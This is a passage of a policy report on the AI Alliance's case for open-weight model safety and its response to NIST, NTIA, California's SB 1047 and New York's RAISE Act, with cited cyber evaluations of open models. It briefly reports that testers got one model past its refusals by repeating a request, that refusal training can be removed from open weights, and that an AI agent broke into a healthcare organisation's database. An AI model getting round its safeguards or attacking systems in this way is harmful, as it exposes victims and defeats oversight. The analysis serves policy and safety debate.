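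- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half of the groups.

These results strongly support the case for better documentation that Sokol and her colleagues made in 2024. They also suggest that the cards have so far done little to change how most people report their tests. Even so, this is the clearest example of Notre Dame's work spreading beyond its original partners, and it spread through IBM and EvalEval.

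### Other Alliance projects

No one from Notre Dame has turned up in the public credits of the Alliance's other work. The Trust and Safety group's survey of 100 members is the most informative case because it has a proper list of contributors. *The state of open source trust* (Spisak, Greco and colleagues) credits 11 people from Meta, IBM, two other companies and the universities of Toronto and Trento. The list includes academics, but nobody from Notre Dame.

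Contributors to other projects are much less well documented. The AI Alliance names no individual contributors in its description of the education group's catalogue of academic resources for AI. Its *Introduction to Trust and Safety* also names none in describing the Open Trusted Data Initiative, which catalogues data sets with clear origins and licences. For a project on testing AI applications, the AI Alliance lists only Wampler and notes that there are more names to add.

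These records are so incomplete that a missing name is weak evidence that someone did not contribute. Notre Dame researchers may have attended meetings, commented on drafts or suggested data sets without their names appearing on a web page.

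## The Alliance's position on the safety of open models

The AI Alliance made its most detailed known case for the safety of open models in 2024, when NIST asked for comments on some draft guidance, *Managing Misuse of Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). NIST had written the draft mainly for the companies that first develop these powerful general-purpose models, and gave them seven objectives, such as anticipating misuse, preventing theft of the model and responding to misuse after release. The AI Alliance objected that parts of the draft did not suit open models. It argued that:

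- policymakers should judge a model by the risk it adds;
- the people who deploy a model can often prevent misuse better than its developer can;
- outside scrutiny makes open models safer;
- rules that require developers to monitor a model or withdraw access to it do not fit a model that anyone can download.

### Marginal risk

A technology's marginal risk is the risk it adds to that of existing technologies. If a library book explains how to pick a lock as well as a chatbot does, the chatbot adds little risk. The Alliance wanted NIST to use this standard so that open models would not face stricter rules than other equally dangerous systems. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton also recommended it to the US government in the same year, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

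The main difficulty is choosing the baseline. "Existing technologies" could mean the best closed models, the open models already in circulation, or a world without AI. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before its planned open release. One test asked it to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. In the other, it had to break through a simulated company network in 32 steps. The results that CAISI (2026) published give a different impression with each baseline:

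| Baseline | Kimi K3's result | Baseline's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading US closed models | Ran its own code on the target in 0 of 41 browser tasks; reached step 17 of the network attack on average | 20 of 41 tasks; step 28.5 |
| GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026 | Scored 32% on the browser test; reached step 17 | 24%; step 11 |
| A human expert without AI | Finished the whole network attack in 1 of 10 attempts | Would need about 20 hours |

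Kimi K3 seems to add no risk beyond that of the closed models, but the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an attacker might get more help from it than from a stronger model that refuses. However, the simulated network had no defenders, so the test probably overstates what any of these models could do to a well-protected company.

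Small additions can also build up. Suppose that criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year, and that each of ten new open models adds 2% to the number left by the last. The first model raises the total to 102 and the second to about 104. After the tenth it is

100 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 122

No single model added more than 2.4 attacks, yet the total rose by about 22%. A regulator who stepped in only when a model added more than 5% to the current risk would never step in. If the regulator instead kept the original 100 attacks as the baseline, the third model would push the total past the 5% threshold, to about 106.

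A supporter of the Alliance could reply that this means blaming the third developer for the first two models. Blocking the third would prevent only about two attacks a year, because people would still have the others. Open models also help defenders find and fix flaws, so a release might lower the total. These are good reasons to allow one particular release but weaker reasons to allow every release, and the Alliance did not explain in its comment how anyone should keep track of the total.

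Evidence from real attacks gives some support to both sides. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), about a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", security-testing software that lets AI agents find and exploit weaknesses. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes NCSC officials as saying that the attackers combined this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Restricting a model to an API evidently does not stop all criminals from using it.

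Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency thought AI tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. If marginal risk means new kinds of attack, these tools added almost none. But the agency also found that they made attackers faster and more thorough and lowered their costs, and more attacks of a familiar kind still cause more harm. The published accounts do not show what share of the attacks used open models.

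Low cost is probably a large part of what open models add. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost about $0.28 per cyber task it could solve reliably. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model with similar skills on those tests, cost $12.50 for the same tasks.

### Developers and deployers

NIST's draft concentrated on a model's first developer. The AI Alliance replied that a company building an application makes many of the decisions that matter for safety when it chooses the task, picks a model, adapts it with its own data and monitors the result. The same technical task can also carry very different risks, and the Alliance gave the example of summarising a restaurant's lunch options or the threats from a terrorist organisation. Since no developer can foresee every use, the Alliance wanted NIST either to cover everyone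 involved or to limit developers' duties to the risks they are best placed to handle.

This argument works well for accidents, because a hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' symptoms knows more about the dangers than the model's developer does and has good reason to avoid them. It is much weaker for deliberate misuse, the main subject of NIST's draft, because a criminal who downloads a model is its deployer and has no wish to make it safe.

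Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker simply named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in. Johnson reports that within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database. No responsible deployer was in a position to intervene.

The Alliance accepted that developers should attack their own models before release to find faults, train them to behave safely, and supply guides and safety tools to deployers. It could add that potential victims can protect themselves, as the NCSC's advice implies, but they may have less time to do so than they used to. AISI found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September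 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

### Outside scrutiny

The Alliance also argued that openness improves safety because more people can test a model, find its weaknesses and help correct them. This familiar argument for open-source software applies less well to AI models, because nobody can check billions of weights for mistakes the way a programmer can read code. The Alliance acknowledged elsewhere in its comment that a model has "no program code to define the application behavior".

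Access to the weights is still useful to researchers, who can study what happens inside a model while it produces an answer, or retrain it and see what changes. They usually can't do either through an API. AISI is worried about open release, but it counts this access among the benefits and relies on it for some of its own research.

However, finding a fault does not fix it in copies people have already downloaded. When someone finds a security hole in ordinary software, most users want the repair. If researchers find that a model will help with cyberattacks, the developer can publish a safer version, but criminals will keep the old one. They can also remove safeguards from the new one, since anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks at first when AISI tested it, but the testers got it to comply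 just by repeating the request.

The Alliance's best answer is that open models help researchers understand weaknesses that closed models share. Studying an open model can therefore make AI safer in general, even if it can't make every copy of that model safe.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

NIST's draft recommended that developers be able to monitor how people use a model, adjust its behaviour after release and withdraw access. The AI Alliance called this "inconsistent with the very nature of open foundation models". It proposed alternatives that open developers could carry out, including a way for users to report harmful outputs and rewards for people who find security flaws. It also asked NIST to apply its advice on keeping weights confidential only to proprietary models, since anyone can download the weights of an open model.

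The Alliance is right that these controls do not work on downloaded weights. AISI agrees that release permanently destroys them, but concludes that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Developers may be unable to follow a safety rule because the rule is badly designed or because what they want to do is unsafe. The Alliance's point about theft has the same weakness. Theft of a dangerous model matters because the thief can use it without any controls, and an open release lets everyone do that.

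One can accept all this and still support most open releases. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) urged the US government to stop the weights of "high-risk" models from becoming widely available, which would leave other models unaffected. The Alliance may have some sympathy with this. Its *Open Innovation Principles for AI* encourages developers to choose the highest level of openness that suits "the needs and context of their projects", so it does not require every developer to release everything.

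The Alliance did not tell NIST what level of risk, if any, should keep a model closed. This is the biggest gap in its argument, because a developer can later release a model it wrongly withheld but can't take back one it wrongly released. The Alliance's strongest reply is that caution by some developers may achieve little. It warned NIST that strict guidelines would hold back responsible developers while less responsible ones carried on. TechInformed reported that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, which American guidance would not necessarily have prevented.

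### The NTIA report

The Alliance had already made a similar case to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was preparing a report on open-weight models for President Biden. The Alliance mentions its submission, one of 362, in *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment*. According to the Open Source Initiative, the Alliance asked for regulation based on independent research into how to measure marginal risk. It also wanted the government to weigh that risk against the benefits of open models, such as wider access and economic growth.

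In July 2024 the NTIA advised the government not to restrict the weights of open models "at this time". The AI Alliance welcomed the report, which was a clear success for supporters of open models. Many others had argued for the same result, though, and it is impossible to tell how much the Alliance's submission mattered. The NTIA also wanted the government to keep collecting evidence about specific risks and be ready to act on it, so its 2024 conclusion does not settle what the government should do about the more capable models of 2026.

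### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test whether those models could help cause mass casualties or very damaging cyberattacks. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million or took more than a set amount of computing power to train, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing service for researchers.

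The Alliance raised concerns about the bill in May 2024 and later asked for a veto. It argued that the bill would burden open-source development, leave start-ups with fewer advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary ones. It reasoned that developers might stop releasing models if they feared being held responsible for everything other people did with them.

Supporters replied that the cost threshold would spare nearly all start-ups. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, said it would hold AI companies to the same standards as makers of other products. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, recalled that technology companies had threatened to leave California over its 2018 privacy law but had stayed. These replies address the charge that the bill would directly burden small companies, but do less to address the worry that start-ups would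 lose the free models they build on, since those often come from the large developers that the bill did cover.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in risky settings. His objection about use is close to the Alliance's view, but his objection about size and cost could equally support a broader law.

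During the debate over the bill, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Markup that if it passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, but by June 2026 a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model. Other causes were clearly enough to put a Chinese model ahead, though this doesn't show that the bill would have been harmless.

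The Alliance repeated its case in *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, which argued that existing laws could often cover AI and that the "biggest unknown" was the risk from downstream use. In September 2025, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to disclose more about their safety practices.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and guard against severe harm. On 10 June 2025 the AI Alliance Association (2025) wrote to the leaders of the state legislature to oppose the bill. The letter is much more forceful than the NIST comment and calls the bill a probable "de facto ban on the release of large open source models in New York".

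The Association's main objection was that the bill would make open developers liable for harm they could not prevent, because other people control how an open model is used. It also complained that the bill relied on "untested concepts", such as whether a developer could reasonably have foreseen the harm. This complaint is weak because courts have long used reasonable foreseeability to decide whether someone was negligent, although they have little experience applying it to AI models.

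The Association also objected to the bill's use of computing power to decide which models to cover. It called the threshold arbitrary because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computation. That is true, but it suggests that the bill might miss dangerous small models, which is little reason to leave large ones unregulated. The threshold is also practical, because developers can calculate in advance whether a model will cross it, and small developers can safely ignore the law.

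Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, said its burden was light and that companies would have no economic reason to withhold their models from New York. The legislature passed the bill two days after the Association's letter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so the Association's prediction has not been fully tested. Meta's release of a very large open-weight model in October 2026 suggests that the law had not deterred every American developer.

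### Statements in 2026

The Alliance's public statements in 2026 have focused more on campaigning than on the details of safety. By July the AI Alliance Association was warning of "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models". It planned to spend members' dues on a publicity campaign, explanatory articles, briefings for Congress and a proposed policy framework for AI. In August the AI Alliance compared closed AI services to the walled-off online services of the early 1990s, which the open internet later replaced. Its blog posts from September to early November were about Project Tapestry and national control of AI.

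Some Alliance members have also campaigned separately. On 24 July about two dozen companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that compares open-weight models to the open-source software behind most of the internet. AI News (2026) named IBM, Meta, ServiceNow and Hugging Face among the signatories. It is unclear whether the Alliance itself signed.

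None of these statements discusses the newer evidence from AISI and the NCSC in detail. The Alliance's 2024 comment is therefore still the best guide to its reasoning, even though open models have become much more capable since.

### Whether members share these views

Membership in the Alliance does not imply agreement with its policy positions. The Alliance told NIST that its comment was "not intended to reflect the views of any particular member organization". Such disclaimers are common among coalitions. Partnership on AI's *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024) has a nearly identical one.

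The Alliance has not always been so careful about speaking for its members. Its statement on SB 1047 ends, "We, members of the AI Alliance, share these concerns", but only the Alliance signed it. In the RAISE letter, the AI Alliance Association claimed to represent the open-source AI community, including "academic experts", and again named no individual members. Neither document shows that the Alliance asked every member for its opinion.

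Members can also state their own positions. IBM, Meta, Intel, Hugging Face and Partnership on AI all belonged to the Alliance in early 2024, and all sent the NTIA their own comments. These differed in emphasis. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, IBM stressed the benefits of open innovation, while Partnership on AI said that every foundation model needs some measures against risk.

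The text of the NIST comment, the SB 1047 statement and the RAISE letter does not mention Notre Dame. It is unclear whether the university has taken its own position on either bill or on open weights, or whether it belongs to the Association, which signed the RAISE letter. In 2024 Notre Dame was a member of both the Alliance, which criticised NIST's draft, and NIST's own AI Safety Institute Consortium, so its membership of either group is poor evidence of which side it would have taken.
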